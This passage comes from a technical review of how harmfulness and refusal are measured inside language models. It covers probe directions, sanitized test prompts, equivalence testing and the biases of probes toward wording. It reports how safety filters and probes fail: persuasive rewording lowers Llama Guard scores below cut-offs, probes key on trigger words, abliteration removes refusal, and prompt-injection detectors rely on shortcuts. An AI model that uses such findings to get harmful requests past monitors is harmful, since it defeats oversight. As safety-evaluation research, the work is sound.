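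The team then set each filter to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about one in 20. At that false-positive rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, the models' own refusals caught 32%, and Llama Guard 3 caught nearly 40%.

The two studies may be compatible. Mishra and colleagues found that persuasive wording hardly affected how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but it lowered the scores enough that many fell below the cut-off. Of the requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were worded persuasively. The gap between 75% and 17.8% may therefore reflect differences in the filters' cut-offs more than differences in how well they detect harm.

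Latent Guard caught more (44%) when the team took the same score at the end of the prompt. But the score there follows the model's own refusal, so it would be a poor independent check on that refusal. The end of the instruction remains the better place to measure harmfulness separately from refusal. However, rewording alone can shift the score, which is a drawback for a sanitized test because sanitizing a prompt nearly always rewords it.

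### Signals while the model is answering

A model might also register harm only after it has begun to answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for both signals in the response as well as the prompt in *HARC*. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and used these averages to compute two more directions. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. They found the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, which kept the topic constant.

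The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found the same structure in five model families. In layer 27 of Llama, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response lined up with each other, as did the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. In layer 12, all four directions largely overlapped, so a researcher who looked only there might conclude that the model has a single signal.

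Results from Mishra's team suggest a reason. They found that activations at the end of the prompt become tied to refusal only after roughly the first 40% of a model's layers, and layer 12 of Llama's 32 falls just before that point. Perhaps both positions carry similar information about the request in earlier layers, and the refusal signal develops at the end of the prompt in later ones. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but both imply that the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of token.

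Chua and colleagues also examined prompts to which models had given harmful answers and found that refusal can fail in several ways. Sometimes the harmfulness signal was high before the answer began but the refusal signal was low. In other cases the harmfulness signal was low, with or without a refusal signal. The harmfulness signal often became strong once the model was writing its answer, although it stayed fairly weak for one kind of prompt.

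The model may therefore still register the harm later, even if the harm score is low at the end of the instruction. Checking for this would require letting the model start answering, but 32 tokens are only a sentence or two, so a specialist team might accept the risk.

The researchers also used their findings to train models to refuse when either signal rises. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The harm score should predict refusal better in models trained this way than in ordinary ones. The two signals would also be harder to tell apart, so an evaluator cannot assume that a separation found in one model remains after retraining.

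Reasoning models complicate the measurement further. The end of the prompt is a natural place to look for refusal when the answer begins with the next token, but a reasoning model may first write a long chain of thought. Mishra's team switched reasoning off in two of the Qwen3 models they tested. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that the chain of thought in a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model disrupts simple steering along the refusal direction. In such a model, a refusal signal at the end of the prompt is probably closer to an initial tendency to refuse than to a final decision.

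### Four outcomes for a pair of prompts

To compare a sanitized prompt with the real one, an evaluator needs a harm score at the end of each instruction and a refusal score at the end of each prompt. The prompts can match or differ on each score, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Harm scores | Refusal readings | Likely explanation | Value of the sanitized test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | The model registers similar harm and leans the same way on both | Its result is most likely to carry over |
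| Match | Differ | The edit kept the harm but changed something else that affects refusal | Its result may mislead, although the model registers the harm |
| Differ | Match | The model leans the same way for different reasons | It may be right for this pair but is unreliable for others |
| Differ | Differ | The edit removed or added something that affects both signals | It says little about the real prompt |

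An evaluator is most likely to misread the results when two prompts match in harmfulness but differ in refusal. Suppose a model gives similar harm scores to her invented organism and the real pathogen, but leans towards refusing only the real one. If she checks only harmfulness, she will approve the invented version as a substitute. When the model answers it, she will wrongly conclude that the model would also help with the real pathogen. The fine-tuning result makes this a realistic concern.

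Checking only refusal can also mislead her. The model may lean towards refusing the invented prompt only because it contains an alarming word, as Gemma did with the request for synonyms. In that case, the sanitized test may give the right answer for this pair but might give the wrong one if the same prompt were worded more calmly.

These outcomes are inferred from studies of single prompts, most of them from public collections of harmful requests, so nobody has shown how often each outcome occurs in the cases that matter most.

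A match also doesn't show whether the readings are high or low, so the evaluator still has to compare them with the readings for her two controls. If both prompts score as low on harmfulness as the question about yeast, the sanitized test may still predict the model's behaviour correctly. But she will have found that the model doesn't represent the real request as dangerous, which is a more serious problem.

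## Measuring how alike two prompts are inside the model

To compare the harmfulness of two prompts, an evaluator chooses where to read the activations, fits a harmfulness direction, projects both prompts' activations onto it, and subtracts one projection from the other. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

### From activations to harm scores

The researcher first chooses which token and layer to read. For harmfulness, she uses the token at the end of the instruction, because readings at the end of the prompt follow refusal more closely. The choice of layer varies between studies. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes directions at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of a model's depth. Others fit a direction at every layer and keep the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts in a validation set (prompts held back for such choices).

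How much the layer matters depends on the model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared the layers of small models from four families. In three families, AUROC stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In Qwen2.5, it fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24. It is safer to choose a layer before scoring the prompt pairs, because an evaluator who tries 32 layers afterwards may well find one where almost any two prompts match.

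Next she fits the direction by subtracting one average from another:

*w = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖*

Here *m_harmful* and *m_harmless* are the average activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing by that length makes *w* one unit long. The two sets must not include the pairs she wants to test. Few evaluators have a hundred other genuinely dangerous prompts, so she will probably fit the direction on milder public ones and assume that it also works for dangerous ones.

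The harm score of a prompt *p* is the projection of its activation *h(p)* onto that direction, and the paired gap is the difference between two scores:

*s(p) = w · h(p)*

*d = s(real prompt) − s(sanitized prompt)*

A positive gap means sanitizing lowered the score. Using gaps instead of two separate averages keeps differences between topics out of the result, because each gap compares a sanitized prompt only with its own original.

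A score's name may not match what it measures. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) calls its projection a "harmfulness score" but takes it along the refusal direction. A direction that separates refusing from agreeing can score harmless prompts above harmful ones. This happened in 77% of the matched sets in *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* (2026), where, for example, vanilla extract scored higher than sarin gas.

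### What an 85% retention can hide

Suppose that ordinary requests average 0 on the harm score, real hazardous prompts average 10 and their sanitized versions average 8.5. (The numbers are invented.) The obvious summary is

*retention = (8.5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 85%*

and it is tempting to report that sanitizing keeps 85% of the harmfulness.

The figure depends heavily on which prompts set the zero point. Ordinary requests for recipes and emails differ from hazardous ones in subject, length and vocabulary as well as in harm. If harmless prompts that match the hazardous ones in these other respects average 6, then six of the ten points have nothing to do with harm. With the matched prompts as the baseline, retention is (8.5 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 62.5%.

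An average can also hide differences between pairs. An average of 8.5 could come from every sanitized prompt scoring close to 8.5, or from eight out of ten scoring 10, the same as their originals, and the other two scoring 2.5. In the second case, a fifth of the sanitized prompts have lost most of the signal and would make poor substitutes.

The scale also has no fixed relation to danger. A harm score is a distance in activation space, so a prompt that scores 10 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 5. If a model starts refusing somewhere between 8.5 and 10, those last 1.5 points matter more than all the others because they determine whether it refuses.

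### Comparing whole activations instead

A harm score discards almost everything in the activation vector. The most direct alternative is the cosine similarity between the two prompts' whole activation vectors, which requires no labelled prompts or fitted direction. However, harmfulness may make up only a small part of what those vectors encode.

Suppose a real hazardous prompt has a harm score of 10, and the rest of its activation, at right angles to the harmfulness direction, has a length of 100. A harmless prompt with the same remainder and a harm score of 0 would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. If a fictionalized prompt keeps the harm score of 10 but changes the topic, so that the remainders have a similarity of only 0.9, its overall similarity to the real prompt is about 0.90, and the harmless prompt looks like the better match when whole activations are compared.

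Measurements in real models suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Llorente-Saguer found that the main axis of variation among ordinary prompts was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, at about 82 degrees. Ranking prompts along that axis separated harmful from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.665. The belief score in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also uses cosine similarity, but it subtracts one similarity from another, which cancels much of what all prompts share.

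An evaluator can also test whether a probe transfers, by fitting it to separate sanitized prompts from harmless ones and then checking whether it also separates real hazardous prompts from harmless ones. If it does, both sets differ from the harmless prompts in roughly the same direction. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a difference in their size. If the real prompts scored 10, the sanitized ones 3 and the harmless ones 0, the probe could separate both sets from the harmless prompts perfectly even though sanitizing had removed 70% of the score.

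A failed transfer is also hard to interpret. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B that averaged about 90% accuracy on test data from the same source. On harmful requests and school maths problems from other datasets, accuracy fell to 65%, or 60% for probes that read the residual stream. The new prompts may have lacked the signal. Alternatively, all their scores may have shifted together, putting many on the wrong side of the fixed cut-off used to measure accuracy, even though harmful prompts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones.

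Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between prompts within each set. The evaluator measures how far apart the real prompts are, does the same for the sanitized prompts, and correlates the two tables of distances. A high correlation means that requests that are close together in their real form are also close together after sanitizing. A low correlation could reveal that sanitizing has scrambled the distinctions between requests. RSA cannot detect a shift that is the same for every prompt, because moving all the prompts by the same amount in the same direction leaves the distances between them unchanged. The correlation is then perfect, however much the harm score has fallen.

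RSA has a deeper problem, which it shares with other methods that treat the strongest signals as the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It computed both correctly on every held-out example, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the complex one for about 5%.

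This imbalance distorted comparisons between networks. According to RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the simple feature, and very different from one that computed only the complex feature. Even networks trained on the complex feature alone did not look particularly similar to one another. This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the representation. A complex feature can also take several forms that do not map neatly onto each other, which spreads out its signal.

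A prompt's topic and sentence form are plausibly simple features. Whether an answer would help someone cause mass casualties may be a complex one, because it depends on a combination of organism, purpose and detail. If so, comparing two prompts' whole activations would mainly show whether their topic and form match. This extrapolates from toy networks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

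Using another similarity measure may not help, because cosine similarity gave similarly biased results. Changing the activations and observing the output gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to change with the same biased tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another.

The harm score avoids part of this problem because the labels identify harmfulness even when it explains little of the total variation. But the score measures only differences along one straight line, so two prompts could have equal harm scores and still differ in some aspect of danger that the model represents in a more complicated way.

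### How far one direction can be trusted

Llorente-Saguer ran the broadest test of such directions, on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model (before any training to follow instructions), an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, whose refusal direction had been removed. He fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested it on other prompts, including some from three datasets he hadn't used for fitting.

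The best directions reached an average AUROC of 0.982. Abliterated models, which have had refusal removed, each scored within 0.003 of their instruction-tuned counterparts. That fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The results were weaker on a second measure. When he set the cut-off so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, an average of 79.7% of harmful prompts did. The other fifth, although openly harmful, scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless prompts. These figures come from directions that he tuned further to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The plain difference of averages, as in the formula above, did almost as well on AUROC (0.975), but only 70.6% of harmful prompts exceeded the cut-off when it was set the same way.

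An evaluator with one pair of prompts should therefore expect noisy scores. If her sanitized prompt scores low, the edit may have removed the harm, or the prompt may be one of the many harmful requests that score low anyway. A high AUROC does not help her decide which, because it measures how well the direction separates two large groups, not how closely it places two individual prompts.

The method of reading activations mattered even more. One method takes the highest value that each number in the vector reaches at any token of the request. Another reads only the last token before the answer. In the four instruction-tuned models, both methods separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with average AUROCs of about 0.99. Yet the directions fitted with the two methods were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer. A randomly chosen direction was typically about 88 degrees from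 a fitted one, so the two fitted directions have only a little in common.

He then erased the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 for detection at the last token, but changed by no more than 0.02 for the highest-value method, so the highest-value method hardly depended on the signal that last-token detection used.

Part of this angle may arise because one method is partly picking up harmfulness and the other refusal, since the last token before the answer is where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer writes that he cannot tell from his measurements whether the methods capture the same feature in two ways or find two separate features. Either way, an evaluator who chose a method only by how well it detects harmful prompts could easily choose the wrong one, because the better detector reads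 the position where the result is most entangled with refusal. Reading the last token before the answer caught 90.8% of harmful prompts at the 1% cut-off, compared with 69.3% for the last token of the bare request, which was the closest he came to reading the end of the instruction.

Calling two prompts "equally harmful inside" is therefore incomplete without the method of measurement. The evaluator can say that they score about equally along a direction fitted on certain prompts, at a certain token and layer. With another method, the sanitized prompts in the invented example might keep 40% of the score instead of 85%, and both figures would be correct. She can repeat the comparison with several methods and report all the results. If they agree, her claim no longer depends on one arbitrary choice.

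A researcher also needs to refit the harmfulness direction for each version of a model. Instruction tuning rotated the direction in Gemma 3 so far that the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, compared with 75.1% for the tuned model's own direction. All the models tested were small, and the prompts were short English requests from public datasets, so these figures may not hold for large models or for requests about pathogens.

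### When the kind of harm changes

Even a reliable harm score measures only the amount of harm, not the kind. Requests about a pathogen and about stalking could both score 10, and sanitizing a prompt could change the kind of harm the model represents without changing the score. Whether this can happen depends on whether models have one harmfulness direction or many.

Shah and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, from employment scams to weapons, using ten prompts for each and ten harmless prompts for comparison. Most of their probes read the output of the attention step, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The 55 directions the probes found were very similar. In all but one layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined strength.

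That seems to favour one general harmfulness direction, but other results from the same study count against it. After the team erased a probe's direction, a new probe trained on the remainder was also highly accurate, so information about that category remained elsewhere. Erasing all 55 directions hardly affected the model's behaviour. It gave safe answers to 91% of harmful requests, compared with 89% before. The similarity between the probes may also be partly an artefact. If every probe learned to separate its category from the same ten harmless prompts, all of them could have learned what makes a prompt unlike those ten.

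*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, used far more data and found clearer differences between categories. The study followed seven categories through 39 saved copies of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from before training to the finished version. Each direction was fitted at layer 15 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts.

The directions for different kinds of harm stayed separate throughout training. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together. The direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from them, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Most of this arrangement was in place early in training. The largest shift came when the developers began training the model to follow instructions, which moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the one for general harm,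 though they remained distinct from it.

The same study suggests that any such direction may partly reflect vocabulary rather than harm. AUROC was already very high in the untrained copy of the model, which cannot have learned what harm is, so the probes must have been using the words themselves. When the team rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC in some copies from early in training fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. When they compared harmful prompts with matched harmless prompts of the same structure, AUROC started near chance and rose with training, as expected of something the model learns. Some of the early arrangement of categories may therefore reflect vocabulary too.

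Together, the two studies suggest that a model represents harmfulness with a large shared component and smaller components for particular kinds of harm. A projection onto the shared direction does not measure changes in the smaller components. If an evaluator turns a request about a real pathogen into one about a plague in a fantasy war, the harm score might stay near 10 while the representation moves from weapons towards general violence. If training made the model stricter about biological weapons than about violence, it could answer the two prompts differently despite their similar scores.

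One remedy is to measure how far the edit moved the activation away from the harmfulness direction as well as along it. If *Δ* is the difference between the two activations, the sideways movement is

*r = ‖Δ − (w · Δ) w‖*

*Harmfulness Score vs Deviation*, an interactive chart from the OLMo team, plots this kind of distance for whole categories. For a pair of prompts, *r* would also reflect harmless changes of topic, so the evaluator needs a baseline. She could make the same edit to a harmless request, such as replacing baker's yeast with an invented yeast, and check whether *r* is much larger for the hazardous pair. She could also project both prompts onto a direction for each category and compare the resulting scores. Neither study had a category for requests that would give real help with a biological weapon, so she would have to fit a direction for it herself.

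### Showing that a gap is small enough

The evaluator now has a list of gaps between real and sanitized prompts, which average 1.5 points in the invented example. She might run an ordinary significance test, find no significant difference and conclude that the two versions are equivalent.

That conclusion does not follow, because an ordinary test checks whether there is enough evidence of a difference, and a small study may lack that evidence even when the difference is large. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts it, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." An evaluator could therefore make sanitized prompts more likely to pass by testing fewer of them.

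An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the average gap is negligible. Before looking at any scores, the researcher chooses a margin *M*, the largest average gap she would still regard as unimportant. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out a true average gap of *M* or more, and whether they rule out one of *−M* or less. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the true average gap lies between *−M* and *M*. In practice, she calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average gap and checks that all of it falls inside the margin.

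In the table, the margin is 2 points, the average gap is 1.5, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 3. Only the number of pairs changes.

| Pairs | 90% interval for the average gap | Ordinary test | Equivalence test (margin 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.5 to 3.5 | No difference found | Not shown |
| 50 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Difference found | Not shown |
| 250 | 1.2 to 1.8 | Difference found | Equivalent |

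With eight pairs, the ordinary test detects no gap, but the true gap could still be 3.5 points. With 250 pairs, the test detects a gap, but it is smaller than the one she decided to tolerate. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how models solve puzzles in Korean and English, similarly detected a difference for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, well within the margin of 10.

The verdict then depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares pairs of versions of a language model. Five of the ten pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten with a margin of 0.03. With a margin of 1 point, the sanitized prompts in the example would fail however many pairs the evaluator collected, because the gap is 1.5 points. If she picks the margin after seeing the scores, she is also deciding whether the prompts pass.

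No published margin for harm scores appears to exist, but papers in other fields offer examples. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used an equivalence test to compare two kinds of probe, with a margin of twice the variation it allowed between the best layers. An evaluator could set a margin for harm scores by rewording some hazardous prompts without changing the request and measuring how much the scores move. A gap within that range would be no larger than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

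She could also base the margin on behaviour, by measuring how much a harm score has to change before the model responds differently. That amount may depend on the direction of the change. When Pace and colleagues pushed activations towards harmfulness, Olmo's refusal rate rose from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases, while pushing the other way lowered it only modestly. A sanitized prompt that scores 1.5 points too high might therefore mislead her more than one that scores 1.5 points too low, and an equivalence test can allow for this by using a different limit on each side.

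Passing the test still doesn't show that any particular pair is closely matched. The last row of the table could describe 250 pairs whose gaps scatter evenly around 1.5, most of them between −1.5 and 4.5, or 200 pairs with no gap and 50 in which the sanitized prompt lost 7.5 of its 10 points. Both cases have the same average and standard deviation. So she should also report how many pairs fall outside the margin and examine how the edit changed each one.

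## Whether probes respond to harm or to wording

An equivalence test on harm scores depends on how well the direction used to compute them measures harm. If the harmful prompts used to fit that direction share a style, the direction may partly measure style. A sanitized prompt often keeps the style of its original, so it could score high even if the model represents no harm in it. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that her edit preserved the harm.

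Punctuation alone can distinguish a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful prompt he used from AdvBench ended with a full stop, while almost none of the instructions from Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, did. A classifier given only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, matching a very good probe. He stripped the punctuation before fitting his directions, but differences in phrasing and vocabulary are harder to notice and remove.

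### Probes that flag harmless prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much of harm probes' success comes from such differences. They read the last-layer activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, at the last token of each prompt. They trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

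The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from collections they were not trained on. They detected at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and at most 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and some detected almost none. They still classified most prompts from Dolly, an unseen collection of ordinary instructions, as harmless.

Naive Bayes classifiers, a much simpler method, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar collections. They count how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. They have no access to a language model's activations, so the words alone were enough to tell the collections apart.

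In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt while preserving its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They call this sanitizing, but the edit also removes the harmful aim. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless.

Low accuracy here means that the probes flagged harmless text as malicious. At 8% accuracy, a probe labels 92 out of 100 requests like the one about bread harmful. The paper is easy to misread here because the team writes in one passage that a probe that understood harm would perform much worse on cleaned prompts. The scoring is clear from their description of the next experiment, in which they had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The probes then correctly called 82.7% to 100% of them benign.

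| Prompts in the test | Correct label | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | Harmful or harmless | Above 98% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% |
| Harmful prompts with the harm removed | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The same cleaned prompts after rewording | Harmless | 82.7–100% |

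The probes also wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which include some with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned two surface features, the phrasing of the instructions and a set of trigger words.

The evidence that probes respond to wording is strong, although the rewording experiment supports this less than the near-perfect recovery suggests. Every prompt in that experiment was harmless, so a probe that classified all unfamiliar phrasing as benign would have scored 100%. A companion test could reword the harmful prompts to see whether the probes still flag them. The HarmBench and AdvBench results suggest that they often would not, since the probes missed most of those prompts, which were both harmful and unfamiliar.

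Such a probe could therefore mislead an evaluator in both directions. It might give a sanitized prompt a high score because the prompt resembles the public ones used in training, and give a real hazardous prompt a low score because a specialist wrote it in the measured language of a laboratory protocol, unlike the prompts in AdvBench.

### Whether the model lacks a harm signal

A model may represent harm even if a probe trained on its activations learned style instead. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training set starts with "How to make" and no harmless one does. A probe that detects the opening words will get a perfect score, and so will one that detects harm. The training data therefore don't favor the probe that detects harm, even if the model represents harm clearly.

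Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the models could recognise harm. When the team asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The team concludes that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the wording may have helped the models too, and the published results for this test don't rule that out because they don't include the cleaned prompts or XSTest. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts as well would have been a better test.

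The team also plotted the activations along their main axes of variation and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions clustered together. They take this as evidence that a prompt's form shapes its representation more than its meaning does. That may be true of the largest differences between prompts. But a model can reliably compute a feature that accounts for only a small part of the variation, as the toy networks in the previous section showed.

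As with Shah and colleagues' probes, some of the poor accuracy on new collections may come from the fixed cut-off rather than a missing signal. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided this problem by measuring how well probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, which requires no cut-off. They used 13 collections of prompts and tested each harmful collection with a probe that had not trained on it. For HarmBench on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench prompts on the same model, depending on the training data. The studies trained their probes differently, so the cut-off may explain only part of the gap.

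David and Fomin also added an instruction after each prompt to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, and they read the activations at the end of that instruction. The AUROC on HarmBench rose to 0.91. Across all the collections, however, an instruction to classify the prompt as "A" or "B" worked about as well for Llama and Gemma, so the improvement in ranking came mainly from the classification format rather than the mention of malice. For this reason, David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

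Harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from harmful ones show more clearly what a probe responds to. When Llorente-Saguer ranked harmful prompts against the safe questions in XSTest, his directions reached average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998, which would be difficult if they responded only to alarming words. This result can be consistent with the high false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. A question about killing a Python process may score above the cut-off that separates AdvBench from Alpaca and still score below a request for help with murder.

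Probes do worse when the harmful and harmless requests share a topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used 450 manually reviewed pairs of requests with the same subject and similar framing that asked for different actions. Some probes that ranked prompts well on their original data were much worse at ranking these pairs, and adjusting the cut-off did not remove all their errors.

### Training on better contrasts

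Wang and colleagues say that learning surface patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", because several kinds of classifier failed in the same way. But they trained all the classifiers on the same sort of data. If the data caused the problem, adding harmless examples that look like harmful ones should help.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests this on a related task, detecting prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. The standard test compares moments when an agent has just read such text with other moments in the same conversations. A baseline that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and didn't use the model at all, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, detecting the attacks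 almost as well as the probes did.

They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. One was the same moment in the same task without the injected text, and the other contained a harmless notice formatted like an attack. Across six models, on applications the probes had trained on, false alarm rates fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the first kind and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the second. The classifier had not changed, so the improvement came from the data.

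Each kind of example mainly fixed the shortcut it was designed for. In a separate comparison, adding only the clean versions of the attacked moments cut the typical false-alarm rate on such moments from 57% to 22%, but the rate on formatted notices fell only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the formatted notices cut the rate on notices to 12%. Adding harmless questions with alarming words to a training set may therefore not stop a probe from relying on sentence structure or length.

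Training on matched examples can make a probe more specific, but it doesn't ensure that the probe works in new applications. In applications absent from the training data, probes trained this way flagged 58% of attacks written without special formatting at the default cut-off, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the standard data.

Better contrasts may also change which layer is best to probe. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, harm probes worked best in early to middle layers when the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones, and in much later layers when they were hard to distinguish. This is what one would expect if early layers represent suspicious words and later layers represent what the user wants. An evaluator who picks a layer using an easy contrast, such as AdvBench and Alpaca,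 could therefore choose one suited to detecting vocabulary rather than intent.

### Wu and Wei's minimal pairs

A minimal pair is the strictest version of this idea, because its two prompts differ only in the words that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a very large number of pairs after finding that the labels in public datasets could be predicted from wording. On the 14 public safety datasets where they could score it, a classifier that only counts words and two-word phrases had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

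They built their general-harm dataset of 522,671 pairs by taking requests from 31 public sources and having Anthropic's model Claude write both lines of each pair. The first line is the harmful request as a real person might type it, and the second is a harmless request that keeps as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Because Claude wrote both lines, a probe cannot separate them by their source, as it could with AdvBench and Alpaca.

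Single words could still reveal the label. For instance, Claude used "never" more often in the harmful lines and "own" more often in the harmless ones. Wu and Wei counted such words as the pairs were written and had Claude use them in the opposite line of later pairs. They also rejected harmful lines that contained obvious words such as "hack" or "steal". After all the pairs were written, those with "never" in only the harmful line still outnumbered those with it in only the harmless line by 13,896. Further edits reduced this gap to 7,377, or about 1.4% of all pairs.

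Although the pairs are called minimal, the two lines typically differ by seven words, and only 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer. A separate check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept these pairs in the dataset.

### How probe error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Developers normally add refusal training after the base stage, so the probes were probably not just reading a learned tendency to refuse. The general-harm results below come from the seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a probe that reads every layer and every token. The measure is probe error:

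*E = 1 − AUROC*

An error of 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. The first scaling law describes how the lowest error a probe can reach depends on *N*, the model's size in billions of parameters:

*E(N) = A · N^(−α)*

On the general-harm task, *A* is 0.054 and *α* is 0.412, so doubling model size multiplies the error by about 0.75. The formula gives an error of about 0.072 for the smallest model, 0.023 for the 7B model and 0.009 for the 72B model. All seven measured errors are within 0.012 of the formula's values.

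The second law adds the number of labelled examples, *D*:

*E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)*

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As *D* grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches *E(N)*. Because *D* is multiplied by *√N*, larger models need fewer labels to get equally close to their lowest error. The constant *B*, which sets how many labels are needed, is 112 for this task.

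This formula fits the general-harm results rather loosely. The typical miss is 0.040 and the worst is 0.122, a large amount when the errors themselves are often below 0.1. With about 920 labels, for example, the formula gives an error of 0.04 for the 7B model, while the measured error was 0.10. Wu and Wei also fitted a version with another constant, *g*, which lets the error fall more gradually:

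*E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)*

With *g* at 0.422 and *B* refitted to 53, the typical error falls to 0.012 and the largest to 0.030. At 920 labels, this version predicts 0.10 for the 7B model, which matches the measurement. An evaluator planning a harm probe should use this version because the simpler formula is too optimistic about small sets of labels.

The measured curves show how many labels each model needed:

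| Target AUROC | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 600 | 96 | 32 or fewer |
| 0.85 | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| 0.95 | Not reached with a million | 19,000 | 790 |

Llorente-Saguer's directions reached an AUROC of about 0.98 with 200 labelled prompts, even in very small models. With 200 labels on Wu and Wei's pairs, a 7B model would score between 0.80 and 0.85. Some of the difference comes from the kind of probe, because a probe that reads every token learns slowly. On another of Wu and Wei's tasks, judging whether statements are true, a simpler probe that reads one token did better with few labels. But much of the gap probably comes from the harder contrast in their pairs, so a near-perfect AUROC on 200 public prompts is not enough to show that a probe responds to harm.

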